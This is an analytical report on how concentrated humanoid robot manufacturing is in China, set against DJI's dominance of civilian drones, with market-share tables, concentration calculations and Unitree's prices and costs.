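# Who Will Make the World's Robots: Supply Concentration, Security and the Drone Precedent

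## What are general-purpose robots, and who makes them today?

A general-purpose robot is intended for many different tasks, rather than built or programmed for one. For decades almost every robot did a single job, and a typical one was a factory arm that welded the same seam all day. In the past few years companies have begun to put AI models into machines that have hands and can walk or roll, hoping that the same machine can sort parcels in one building and stock pharmacy shelves in another. Chinese firms make most of these machines. Civilian drones are the obvious comparison, since one Chinese company, DJI, makes most of them and the United States now restricts them on security grounds. How far the comparison holds depends on what the robots can do, who buys them and how many each company makes.

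### Arms, humanoids and robot dogs

The wider field is usually called embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a drone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists "physical AI", "embodied machine intelligence" and "generative physical AI" among the labels that companies prefer, and says the field is too new to have settled on one.

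A fixed industrial arm needs little of this intelligence. An engineer programs its path, a conveyor brings each part to the same spot, and the arm repeats the motion. *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines that each do one job, such as assembly, inspection or sorting. They far outnumber robots with legs. By MERICS's figures, China produced 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, or about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid. Chinese factories install 54% of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

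A humanoid has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. The argument for this shape is that workplaces are already built for people. Barclays (2026), the British bank, describes humanoids by their intended use, as machines that operate in human environments, use existing tools and perform full jobs. But a robot's shape does not determine how many tasks it can do. A humanoid that replays one stored dance is as single-purpose as a welding arm, and a more versatile robot can have six arms, like the one that the appliance maker Midea put into its washing-machine plant in Wuxi in 2025.

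Quadrupeds, four-legged robots commonly called robot dogs, can climb stairs and carry a camera over rough ground, but they usually have no hands, so they are used mostly for inspection and patrol. The US import rule of July 2026 groups them with humanoids, but the market counts that follow cover only humanoids.

Much of what separates a humanoid from a robot arm is software, which the industry divides into a "big brain" and a "small brain". Paul Triolo, an analyst who toured the leading Chinese makers in March 2026, explains the division in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment*. The big brain works out what to do and plans rough movements. The small brain controls the joints at a much higher frequency, using touch and position sensors to correct grip and balance. Nearly all the hope for a general-purpose robot rests on the big brain, for which developers increasingly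 use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

### What humanoids do in late 2026, and for whom

Humanoids are good at staying upright. When Triolo's group pushed and kicked a small robot made by EngineAI, a Shenzhen start-up, it shifted its feet and kept its balance. EngineAI regards walking, balance and performance as largely solved and focuses on hands, which Tech Buzz China shows are the industry's weak point. In the spring of 2026, robots still struggled to handle clothing, bedding, food and objects of varied shape, and to work for long periods without failing. Promotional videos are poor evidence of these abilities because, as MERICS warns, the robots in them seldom act on their own in real time. Usually someone has programmed the moves in advance or is steering the robot.

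How buyers use the machines is a better guide. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, sorted the roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by use. More than 60% went to entertainment and performance or to research and the production of training data. Roughly 19% went to service and guidance, which includes shop work, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. IDC, a competing firm, used different categories for the same half-year and got a similar result. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC found 69% of shipments going to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

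Most humanoids are used for entertainment or research, which includes collecting training data. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded touch and movement. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, therefore runs dedicated sites where robots work through tasks to generate that data. Much of the demand for robots comes from people who are still trying to make them work.

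Some factories use general-purpose robots. Counterpoint Research reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car components. UBTECH, a listed Shenzhen company, has been testing its Walker robots in electric-vehicle plants, where they inspect, sort materials and do simple assembly. MERICS quotes UBTECH's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, a remark that is more credible because it comes from a seller. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications. Interact Analysis, the consultancy Wang writes for, found that most of those projects were small trials that existed because of subsidies, strategic investment or ties between suppliers. The robots could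 not yet combine working without an operator, earning back their cost and switching between tasks.

Triolo saw some companies selling dozens or hundreds of humanoids to research organisations, including government-backed labs that collect shareable training data, and others selling to factories that belonged to their own investors. In the Associated Press report *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, Chan (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that Chinese orders in 2025 came to more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and that many came from state-owned enterprises, for power plants, data centres or entertainment. Because of who the buyers are, these sales, though real, are weaker evidence than ordinary sales of whether the product is worth its price.

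Few of these robots work in homes yet. The same report describes a Beijing cleaning service whose robot can tidy shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags. A human cleaner comes with it. One customer enjoyed watching the robot but found it rather inefficient and too big for a small house.

The mix is changing quickly, though. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues accounted for most of the growth in July to September 2026. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to become the main source of growth within five years, while Wang puts the commercial turning point after 2032. The two forecasts concern slightly different things, since a robot that greets visitors in a park counts as a service robot whether or not it saves labour.

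### Who makes them, and who counted

Five organisations' counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from 13,000 to more than 20,000. The lowest is from Omdia, a technology research firm, and includes 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree of Hangzhou and 1,000 from UBTECH, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counted 16,000 installations, of which AgiBot accounted for 30.4% and Unitree for 26.4%, according to Medi1News (2026). IDC counted about 18,000, including some 5,200 from AgiBot, as CGTN (2026) reported, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) adds that Chinese vendors accounted for 95%. Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000. The China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry body, counted about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone, in a figure published by CNMRA.

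Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 are higher but show the same spread. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the lowest total, 19,100, from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global. At the other end, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the alliance's claim that Chinese vendors shipped more than 30,000.

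| Who counted | Period | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese makers' share | Share delivered in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, in TechNode | 2025 | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | – | – |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | 16,000 | about 4,900 | about 4,200 | – | over 80% |
| IDC, in CGTN and IDC | 2025 | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | – | 95% | – |
| Interact Analysis, in Wang | 2025 | over 20,000 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | over 90% | about 75% |
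| Industry alliance, in CNMRA | 2025 | about 20,000 (Chinese makers only) | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | – | about 70% |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic and GDN Online | Jan–June 2026 | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 97% | – |
| Counterpoint Research | Jan–June 2026 | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | – | – |
| IDC, in Koetsier | Jan–June 2026 | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% | about 78% |
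| Industry alliance, in ChinaTechNews | Jan–June 2026 | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | – | – | – | – |

Counterpoint's latest count, for the third quarter of 2026, is more than 16,000 humanoids shipped, which takes the year's total past 38,000, more than double its figure for all of 2025. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH shipped about three-quarters of them. *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Booster Robotics and Galbot, also Chinese, bring the top five's share to 85%.

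American makers are far behind the Chinese leaders. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that Omdia put Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla at between 150 and 500 robots each for 2025. Counterpoint gave Tesla a higher figure, a share of nearly 5% (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), which would be close to 800 robots. That share put Tesla in the top five, but it dropped out in the first half of 2026, when Leju Robotics, another Chinese company, took fifth place with 650 robots. By Counterpoint's count, then, no American maker shipped more than 650 robots in those six months. 1X, whose NEO robot is meant for homes, has not reached the top five in any of these periods.

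The counts differ so much partly because they cover different events. Interact Analysis counted production, Counterpoint's 2025 figure is for installations, and most of the others are for shipments. A robot that Tesla builds and uses in its own plant is an installation but may never be a shipment, which probably explains some of the gap in Tesla's numbers. The totals also depend on what counts as a humanoid. IDC includes wheeled models, and only 1,300 of the 5,200 AgiBot robots in its 2025 count were full-size; AgiBot also makes half-size and wheeled machines. All of these totals would be considerably smaller if they included only adult-sized machines on two legs.

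Many estimates also rest on what companies report. Unitree announced more than 5,500 humanoid shipments for 2025, while Omdia's January estimate was 4,200. By June, Chan was attributing a figure of over 5,000 to Omdia. The alliance is an industry body and has an interest in reporting large numbers.

The biggest disagreement is over the small makers. Excluding AgiBot and Unitree, Counterpoint counts about 5,300 robots for the first half of 2026 and IDC about 11,400, even though IDC credits both leaders with fewer robots than Counterpoint does. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025, by its industry ministry's count, and nobody seems to know reliably how many robots the smaller ones sell.

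### Where the 85% comes from

At the end of July 2026 the Associated Press reported that China held an estimated share of roughly 85% of the world market for humanoid robots, in a story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The agency gave no source for the number there, but in its early June report Chan cites Barclays research that Chinese humanoid robots accounted for around 85% globally in 2025.

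Barclays, however, said that China accounted for 85% of humanoid *deployments* in 2025, which measures where robots work, regardless of who made them. Between the bank's release and the July story, this became a claim about whose humanoids they were, and then a market share. It is less certain where Barclays got its number. Counterpoint had found that more than four in five of the 2025 installations were in China, and iStart's *AI gets physical* shows Barclays using Counterpoint for another humanoid figure, but this only hints at a common origin.

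TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) misreports IDC's 2026 data in the same way. It says China shipped 77.9% of the world's humanoids, but that is the share Chinese customers bought. Chinese vendors shipped 95%. Both errors understate China's position as a supplier, which is what matters for the comparison with drones. In every count by maker, the Chinese share is at least 90%.

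### Concentration by firm, by country and by part

A 95% share does not show which kind of dependence a buyer faces. A dominant firm can decide on its own to raise prices or drop a customer, while a government can give orders to every firm on its territory at once, even if they compete fiercely. These two risks should be measured separately.

Economists usually measure concentration among firms with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of every firm in a market. It runs from close to zero, for a market of many tiny sellers, to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 70% of the market contributes 4,900 points by itself. If seventeen firms from one country hold 5% each, each contributes 25 points and together they contribute only 425, although their country holds 85% of the market. A competition lawyer would see no problem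 there, but a defence ministry might see a single supplier, and squaring the country's share as though it were one firm gives 7,225.

Humanoids in 2026 fall between those two invented cases. Counterpoint Research puts first-half shares at 43% for AgiBot, 31% for Unitree, 5% for Galbot, 4.4% for UBTECH and 2.9% for Leju. The squares of these shares add up to about 2,860, and the remaining makers, none bigger than Leju, can add at most about 40. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The two leaders contribute about 2,810 points on Counterpoint's figures but only about 1,600 on IDC's, so uncertainty about small makers makes the index uncertain too. Either way, humanoids have two leading firms, close enough to have swapped places in some counts between 2025 and 2026, while drones have one. Measured by country, concentration is much higher, since China's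 95% share alone contributes 9,025 points.

These shares classify robots by the nationality of the company, not the country of assembly. The two measures would differ if a Chinese firm built robots in Vietnam or an American firm built them in Shanghai. For now they nearly match, as MERICS estimates that about 90% of the world's 2025 humanoid production was in China.

Chinese companies also supply most of the humanoids sold outside China, so their lead does not depend on a protected home market. By IDC's count, 78% of humanoids went to customers in China and 22% went elsewhere. Makers from outside China shipped only 5% of the total, so even if they sold all of those robots outside China, Chinese companies supplied at least 17 of the 22 percentage points, or roughly three-quarters of that market. The same calculation with Interact Analysis's less precise figures for 2025 gives at least 60%.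 The absolute numbers are small, about 5,500 robots in six months by IDC's count, and in 2025 the overseas demand came mainly from academic research and entertainment.

The last level is parts, where Chinese and foreign robot makers depend on each other. MERICS reports that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components, including makers of many types of actuator, the units that move a robot's joints. That is a share of companies, which may differ a good deal from a share of parts or of value. But the German firm Schaeffler and the Japanese firms THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning, and most of the big Chinese robot makers use chips or software from the American company Nvidia.

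### The argument from drones

The argument that robot supply will become concentrated, as drone supply did, is a chain of four claims, starting with scale. A maker that ships thousands of units early can spread its design and tooling costs over them, buy parts in bulk and correct its mistakes sooner, so its cost per unit falls faster than that of a rival shipping hundreds. That gap already exists. In 2025 AgiBot and Unitree each shipped thousands of units while their American rivals shipped hundreds, and Chinese state support was behind much of the demand. The average price reported by IDC fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, though a shift towards smaller models would also lower the average.

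Low cost then wins the market, because buyers who would be content with either machine choose the cheaper one, and their orders add to the leader's scale. This claim is harder to test on humanoids, because a sale to a government-backed lab or an investor's own factory is weak evidence that a product won on price. The market may also have more than one winner. MERICS sees a precedent in electric cars, where Tesla faced many state-supported Chinese firms that learned to build cheaply, and where the lead passed to China's industry as a whole rather than to any one company.

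Next, as foreign robot makers shrink, so do the firms that sold them motors, gears and sensors, and the parts makers that survive are those close to the leader's factories. A newcomer elsewhere then has to buy components from suppliers near its competitor, at whatever price and terms they set. If this claim is right, the lead would be hard to reverse, because a government that wanted domestic robots would also have to pay for a domestic parts industry.

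Dependence on a supplier can become a security problem in two ways. The supplier's government can withhold machines or parts, or someone can spy or interfere through the connection that machines already sold keep with the supplier for software updates and data. The US Federal Communications Commission cited both supply disruption and cyberattack in July 2026 when it barred imports of new models of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs.

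## How did one Chinese company come to make most civilian drones?

DJI began in Shenzhen in 2006 as a maker of flight controllers, and by 2015 it had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones. Its share has stayed near or above that level since, while its best-known Western competitors have stopped selling drones to consumers. The reason for DJI's lead matters for robots, because a lead built on good engineering would call for a different response from one built on state money.

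### From hobby kits to the Mavic Pro

A small drone with four or more propellers is unstable and stays level only because a computer called a flight controller reads motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second. In the 2000s hobbyists built these drones themselves, using open-source flight-control software, which anyone may copy and modify. Zhang (2024), in *How China's Drone Manufacturers Leapfrog From Latecomers to Global Leaders*, credits the smartphone boom with turning this hobby into an industry by making sensors far cheaper and batteries better. Frank Wang, an early enthusiast, founded DJI. Another, Chris Anderson, co-founded a rival, 3D Robotics of Berkeley, California, which sold kits and open-source controllers.

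The French company Parrot sold a ready-to-fly drone before DJI did. Its AR.Drone came out in 2010 at $299, and owners steered it from a phone or tablet. It flew for 12 to 15 minutes on a charge and had a weak radio link, so it was closer to a toy than to a flying camera.

DJI's first Phantom, launched in 2013, flew for longer, could carry a camera and could return to its starting point by itself. The Phantom 2 Vision, released the same year, had a built-in camera. By 2014 DJI's revenue had reached $500 million. *Can 3D Robotics put a dent in China's consumer drone dominance?* (Dillow, 2015) cited analysts' estimates that DJI held roughly 70% of a $2 billion consumer market. The Mavic Pro, released in 2016 for $999, folded for carrying and used cameras to avoid obstacles. That October, *Why DJI is succeeding in making and selling drones and 3DR didn't* (Tobe, 2016) cited a forecast that DJI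 would take more than 80% of Christmas sales of drones priced between $300 and $1,500.

### The companies that gave up

3D Robotics made the most direct challenge with its Solo drone, which reached shops in 2015 at $1,000. Anderson called it "the best consumer 'copter ever made". The company bet on software and kept Solo open so that outside developers could write apps and add sensors, as they had for smartphones. One industry analyst thought the drone could be a "Phantom killer".

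But the $1,000 did not include a gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a camera steady in flight. Xconomy's *Layoffs Reflect New Turbulence at High-Flying 3D Robotics* (2016) put the price with a gimbal at $1,400, significantly more than a similarly equipped Phantom 3. Solo was also late and had software faults, according to Tobe, and 3D Robotics had ordered too many from its factory in China. The Robot Report says the company cut the price to $799, plus $199 for the gimbal, to clear the stock. DJI cut further, and Fortune (2016) reported that the Phantom 3 went from nearly $1,000 to about $300 during 2016. "It's no fun watching prices fall by 70% in 9 months," Anderson told the magazine. 3D Robotics tried to raise $45 million and got $27 million. Its staff fell from 350 to fewer than 80, and it turned to business customers such as builders and surveyors.

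GoPro, the American action-camera company, entered the drone market in September 2016 with the Karma. According to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, the Karma cost $1,099 with a GoPro camera, while DJI's drone of the same season cost $999, had 50% more battery life and could avoid obstacles. Some Karmas lost power in flight, and GoPro had to recall them. The company left the drone business in 2018, citing "margin challenges".

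Parrot left the consumer market in 2019 to concentrate on security, mapping and farming. Zhang puts its 2021 share of the US market at 2.5%. Skydio, a Californian start-up whose drones could follow a person through trees without a pilot, stayed in the consumer market longest. It sold its consumer model for $999 from 2019, then dropped consumer drones in August 2023 to serve companies, police forces and the military. Skydio's exit is the hardest to explain by a bad product, because autonomous flight was the one thing its drones did especially well.

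DJI's latest challenger is Insta360, a Shenzhen maker of 360-degree cameras that announced a drone brand in July 2025. Its first model records in every direction at once. 林 (2026), in *影石与大疆苦战一年*, reports that within four months of launch Insta360 had cut the price of the standard kit from 6,799 yuan to 5,499 yuan (about $800). A teardown by the research firm Wellsenn XR put the parts at about 5,512 yuan, slightly more than the discounted price. Insta360's four drone subsidiaries have together lost about 367 million yuan. DJI responded with its own 360-degree drone, the Avata 360. According to 36氪's *大疆落子，全景无人机再无「战事」* (2026), DJI shipped more than 125,000 units in little over a month, but owners had activated only about 50,000, so many were probably still with dealers.

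### Which of DJI's advantages mattered?

DJI designed its own flight controller, gimbal and camera, and none of its early rivals had all three. 3D Robotics knew flight control but relied on GoPro for the camera and sold the gimbal as an extra. GoPro had an excellent camera but little experience of keeping an aircraft in the air. This explanation fits the failures of 2015 and 2016 well, but it fits Skydio less well, since Skydio also designed its drones as a single system and still left the consumer market.

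Tobe and SemiAnalysis put the most emphasis on how close DJI's designers are to its suppliers. SemiAnalysis argues that DJI could get a part from a Shenzhen factory within hours, whereas GoPro, with its designers in California and its manufacturing mostly in China, Malaysia and Japan, needed several weeks for each new version. Shenzhen still has this advantage. 虎嗅's *抢总部的时代过去了，他们在大疆楼下租房抢人，方向没想好，先给2000万……* (2026) estimates that 90% of the core supply chain for smart hardware lies within an hour's travel in the city, so an engineer can change a design in the morning and test a prototype that afternoon. But Insta360 is also in Shenzhen and can use the same suppliers, so location helps to explain why Californian companies lost to DJI but not why Insta360 is losing to it now.

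Speed of release is hard to separate from location, because a company that gets parts in hours can finish products sooner. DJI brought out several generations of Phantom between 2013 and 2016, while 3D Robotics released one mass-market consumer drone of its own design, the Solo. Tobe writes that DJI launched two better and cheaper products while the Solo was delayed. But being based in China and having a decent first product were not enough to keep up with DJI. The Chinese company Yuneec had a competitive drone in its Typhoon Q500 of 2014, but Zhang writes that it updated its products too rarely and stayed too small. Tobe put Yuneec and Parrot together at under 5% of the market in 2016.

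The effect of price cuts is the easiest to see. According to Robohub, DJI regularly cut the price of its previous drone when it launched a better one. A rival's new drone then had to match DJI's latest on features and last year's Phantom on price. 3D Robotics, with a warehouse full of its Solo drones, could do neither. Only a company that can afford such price cuts can compete this way, which raises the question of where DJI found the money.

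DJI came to make most civilian drones partly because it was already selling a lot of them. American investors were willing to fund a competitor. 3D Robotics had raised more than $125 million from investors, while DJI's best-known funding round, in 2015, brought in $75 million at a valuation of $10 billion. But 3D Robotics had nothing like DJI's $500 million of sales in the previous year, which could pay for new designs without further fundraising.

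The same gap in research spending now separates DJI from Insta360. KrASIA's *DJI eyes panoramic drones, extending its quiet dominance into a new frontier* reports that DJI has budgeted 30 billion yuan for research from 2024 to 2030, an average of about 4.3 billion yuan a year, or roughly 5% of its 2024 revenue. Insta360 spent 1.5 billion yuan on research in 2025, nearly double the year before, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that its profit fell 6.6% although sales rose by three-quarters. DJI can spend almost three times as much on research as its nearest rival with little strain on its finances.

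Size also gives DJI power over its suppliers. KrASIA reports that DJI has sent parts back for revision dozens of times to remove small flaws in screws, batteries and lenses, which a small customer could not demand. When memory-chip prices jumped in the first half of 2026, Insta360 named the increase as one reason for a 94% fall in its half-year profit. DJI kept its camera prices competitive over the same months, according to 紫牛新闻's *大疆交出二季度亮眼成绩单* (2026), though the article is so favorable to DJI that it reads like a company release.

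Distribution is the weakest explanation for DJI's success. 3D Robotics had its Solo drone in Best Buy stores across North America within weeks of its release, while DJI had fallen out with its exclusive North American dealer the year before. GoPro already sold its cameras worldwide. DJI's more than 470 shops and some 3,500 agricultural service and repair centres make it harder to displace today, but most of them came after it had won the market.

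### Did subsidies decide it?

Some American manufacturers and members of Congress say that DJI won because the Chinese government subsidized its low prices. According to DroneXL, Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black argued in 2025 that state financial aid had let DJI undercut its competitors and that the same could happen with humanoid robots. Observers at the time of DJI's rise gave other explanations. In 2015, Dillow attributed DJI's lead to entering the market early with a good product at a comparatively low price. In 2016, Tobe attributed 3D Robotics' defeat to problems with suppliers, speed and bugs, and did not mention subsidies.

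The best evidence of state support comes from DJI's lawsuit against the US Defense Department, which had listed it as a Chinese military company. In *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the department, relying heavily on DJI's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a title that China's main economic planning agency awards. DroneDJ (2025) explains that the title brings subsidies, tax breaks and other financial support from several levels of government. DJI replied that the Chinese operations of Volkswagen and Nokia Bell also receive subsidies and hold state designations, but that the Pentagon had not listed them.

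The judge, Paul Friedman, also rejected part of the government's case. According to ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist*, he did not accept that the Communist Party or Chinese ministries directly controlled DJI, and he held that a past state shareholding did not amount to operational control. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reports that an appeals court has since told Friedman's court to reconsider, because his ruling had relied only on the unclassified record.

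Even if the ruling stands, it does not show that subsidies explain DJI's success. The court had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough evidence for its listing, not why DJI outsold 3D Robotics. According to the law firm White & Case, the court found the department's reasoning imperfect in parts but good enough to support the listing. The timing does not fit either, since Congress created the list in a defence act for 2021, about five years after Solo had failed. Showing that subsidies decided the outcome would require knowing how much DJI received between 2013 and 2016. DJI has never listed its shares and does not publish accounts that would show this.

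The subsidy with the clearest size and date is small and recent, and it was for a camera. When DJI launched the Osmo 360 in China in 2025 at 2,999 yuan, government subsidies cut the price to about 2,500 yuan for some buyers. DJI's list price was already 300 yuan below its competitors', according to KrASIA.

Two other facts count against subsidies as the main cause. Zhang writes that Chinese drone makers in general have benefited from subsidies, favourable rules and state-funded research, yet Yuneec, EHang and ZeroTech never came near DJI's share. Aid open to the whole industry cannot explain why one Chinese company beat the others, though it may have helped them all against foreign competitors. 3D Robotics, based in Berkeley, also had its drones made in China, so if the state was making Shenzhen's parts cheaper, the American company got some of the benefit.

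None of this rules out a role for subsidies. A tax break in a good year can pay for a price cut in the next, and a loss-making American start-up had no equivalent. State support probably widened DJI's advantage, though nobody outside the company and the Chinese government can measure by how much. Even without that support, DJI's products and speed would probably have been hard to beat.

### How large is DJI now?

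DJI's revenue was 80 billion yuan ($11.2 billion) in 2024, according to KrASIA. Cheng, in *Why DJI's talent outflow may be a sign of strength, not weakness*, cites market rumours of nearly 80 billion yuan for 2025 and a staff letter in which Wang expected more than 100 billion in 2026. Either growth stopped for a year or the same rumoured figure has been reported for both 2024 and 2025. GizChina's *DJI Just Out-Earned Most of China's Auto Industry. Let That Sink In* (2026) puts the 2025 net profit above 10 billion yuan, but DJI does not have to publish its profit, so this figure deserves some caution.

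Much of this money no longer comes from drones. In the second quarter of 2026 DJI shipped 4.28 million handheld smart cameras, 73% of the world total by IDC's count. Its share was 93% for pocket gimbal cameras, which steady the picture mechanically, and 64% for action cameras. DJI and Insta360, which is also based in Shenzhen, together made up 93% of all handheld smart-camera shipments, according to TechNode's *DJI and Insta360 take 93% of global handheld smart-camera shipments in Q2* (2026). In farming, DJI says it shipped more than 200,000 drones in 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025), and it claims in a release distributed by AAP that over 600,000 are in use worldwide.

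Published estimates of DJI's share of drones range from about 70% to over 80%. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, cites industry estimates of more than 70% of the global consumer market. The Drone Girl (2025) reports 83.48%, citing Dedrone, a company that detects unauthorised drones.

| Source | What the figure covers | Period | DJI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillow, citing analysts | Consumer drones, world | 2015 | about 70% |
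| Tobe, citing a forecast | Drones priced $300 to $1,500 | Christmas 2016 | over 80% |
| Zhang | All drones, world and US | 2018 | over 70% and 80% |
| SemiAnalysis | "Commercial" drones, world; consumer drones, US | 2025 | over 80% and 90% |
| The Drone Girl, citing Dedrone | Drones detected in flight in Europe, the Middle East and Asia | 2025 | 83.48% |
| 林 | Consumer drones, world | 2026 | over 70% |

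Much of the range in estimates of DJI's share comes from counting different things. The share is higher in the United States than in the world as a whole, and higher among mid-priced camera drones than in a market that includes cheap toys. Analysts also define "commercial" differently. Dillow found that some called any drone under $10,000 a consumer product, while others drew the line at $5,000. Dedrone's figure is a share of drones in the air around conflict zones and other sensitive sites, so it can count a drone that flies every day many times and leaves out drones that aren't flown.

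The 70% figure looks more like a convention than a measurement. Analysts were using it in 2015, and writers still use it in 2026, even though GoPro, Parrot and Skydio have since left the consumer market. It also fits badly with other figures cited alongside it. KrASIA gives DJI 70% of a $26.1 billion market, which would be about $18 billion of drones, but DJI reported total revenue of $11.2 billion for 2024, including cameras. Shop prices are higher than what DJI receives, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The evidence supports little more than saying that DJI's share is well over half, and probably more than 70%.

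### The suppliers that Western drone makers left behind

Western consumer drone brands had few Western suppliers to abandon when they left the market. This differs a little from the argument from drones, which implies that American and European parts makers withered when their customers left. 3D Robotics bought finished drones from China, so when it stopped making Solo, the suppliers that lost orders were mostly Chinese. GoPro's manufacturing was mostly in Asia. The sensors and batteries that made small drones possible had become cheap through the smartphone trade, whose component makers were already concentrated around Shenzhen.

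The West lost the chance to build a parts industry for drones because consumer drones were the only civilian product that could have given motor and battery factories large, steady orders. The companies that survived switched to selling to surveyors, police forces and armies, which pay more per drone but buy far fewer. Tobe predicted this in 2016, when he wrote that non-Chinese makers could still succeed in niche markets but not in camera drones.

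Skydio shows how little those smaller markets could support. It designs, programs and assembles its drones in the United States and advertises this to government buyers, but it depended on China for batteries. When Chinese sanctions cut off that supply in late 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring.

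## How much does a humanoid cost, and how does scale lower the cost?

In 2023 Unitree sold its first humanoids for an average of 593,400 yuan, or about $89,000 at October 2026 exchange rates. By early 2026 its cheapest model started at 29,900 yuan ($4,500), one-twentieth of that. The accounts Unitree had to publish before it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026 show that its prices have fallen much faster than its costs.

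### What buyers pay

The $4,500 robot is the compact R1 Air. Unitree's best-selling humanoid is the mid-sized G1, released in May 2024. The prices below for the R1 Air, the G1 and the company's cheapest robot dog come from an English translation, published by saranormous, of Unitree's March 2026 draft filing. 1X opened orders for its NEO in October 2025 and also offered it for $499 a month.

| Robot | Type | Price | Date |
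|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 Air | robot dog | under 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | March 2026 |
| Unitree R1 Air | compact humanoid | from 29,900 yuan ($4,500) | March 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | mid-sized humanoid | from 85,000 yuan ($12,800) | March 2026 |
| 1X NEO | home humanoid | $20,000 | October 2025 |
| Unitree H1 | full-size humanoid | 593,400 yuan ($89,000) on average | 2023 |

Starting prices understate what customers spend. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan ($25,000) in 2025, nearly twice the starting price of a G1. The average includes some full-size robots, and laboratories probably pay extra for versions with better computers and hands. 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that some models were getting cheaper in late 2026 as the supply chain developed.

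### Unitree's price cuts came mostly out of its profit

Unitree's May 2026 prospectus gives the number of robots sold, their average price and the total cost of making them. Dividing the total cost by the number sold gives the cost per robot. Gross margin is the share of the price left after that cost, before spending on research, marketing and administration.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
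| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Cost per humanoid (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Robot dogs sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Cost per robot dog (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 43.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% and the cost of making one fell by 16%. The 2023 figures cover only five robots, which the company regards as a special case because almost nobody else was selling humanoids. From 2024 to 2025, a fairer comparison, the average price fell by 94,000 yuan and the cost by about 19,000, so roughly four-fifths of the price cut came out of Unitree's gross profit per robot. If the smaller G1 made up more of the sales in 2025, the 19,000 yuan overstates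 how much cheaper it became to make the same robot.

Over two years, the average price of Unitree's robot dogs fell by about 8,000 yuan, but their cost per robot fell by about 8,400, so the gross margin rose. Unitree cites growing competition as a reason for cutting the prices of both robot dogs and humanoids, but its earnings per robot fell only on humanoids.

Unitree's overall gross margin rose from 44% to 60% while humanoid prices tumbled, but part of that rise came from a change in what the company sells. Humanoids, which carry the higher margin, grew from under 2% of its revenue in 2023 to 52% in 2025, as Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports, and the margin on humanoids themselves fell every year. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of a cost advantage than Hernández Dalas (2026) suggests in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*.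 Unitree does still seem to have an advantage over its rivals. Its 60% gross margin in 2025 compares with 38% at UBTECH and 41% at Leju, although those companies sell a different mix of products.

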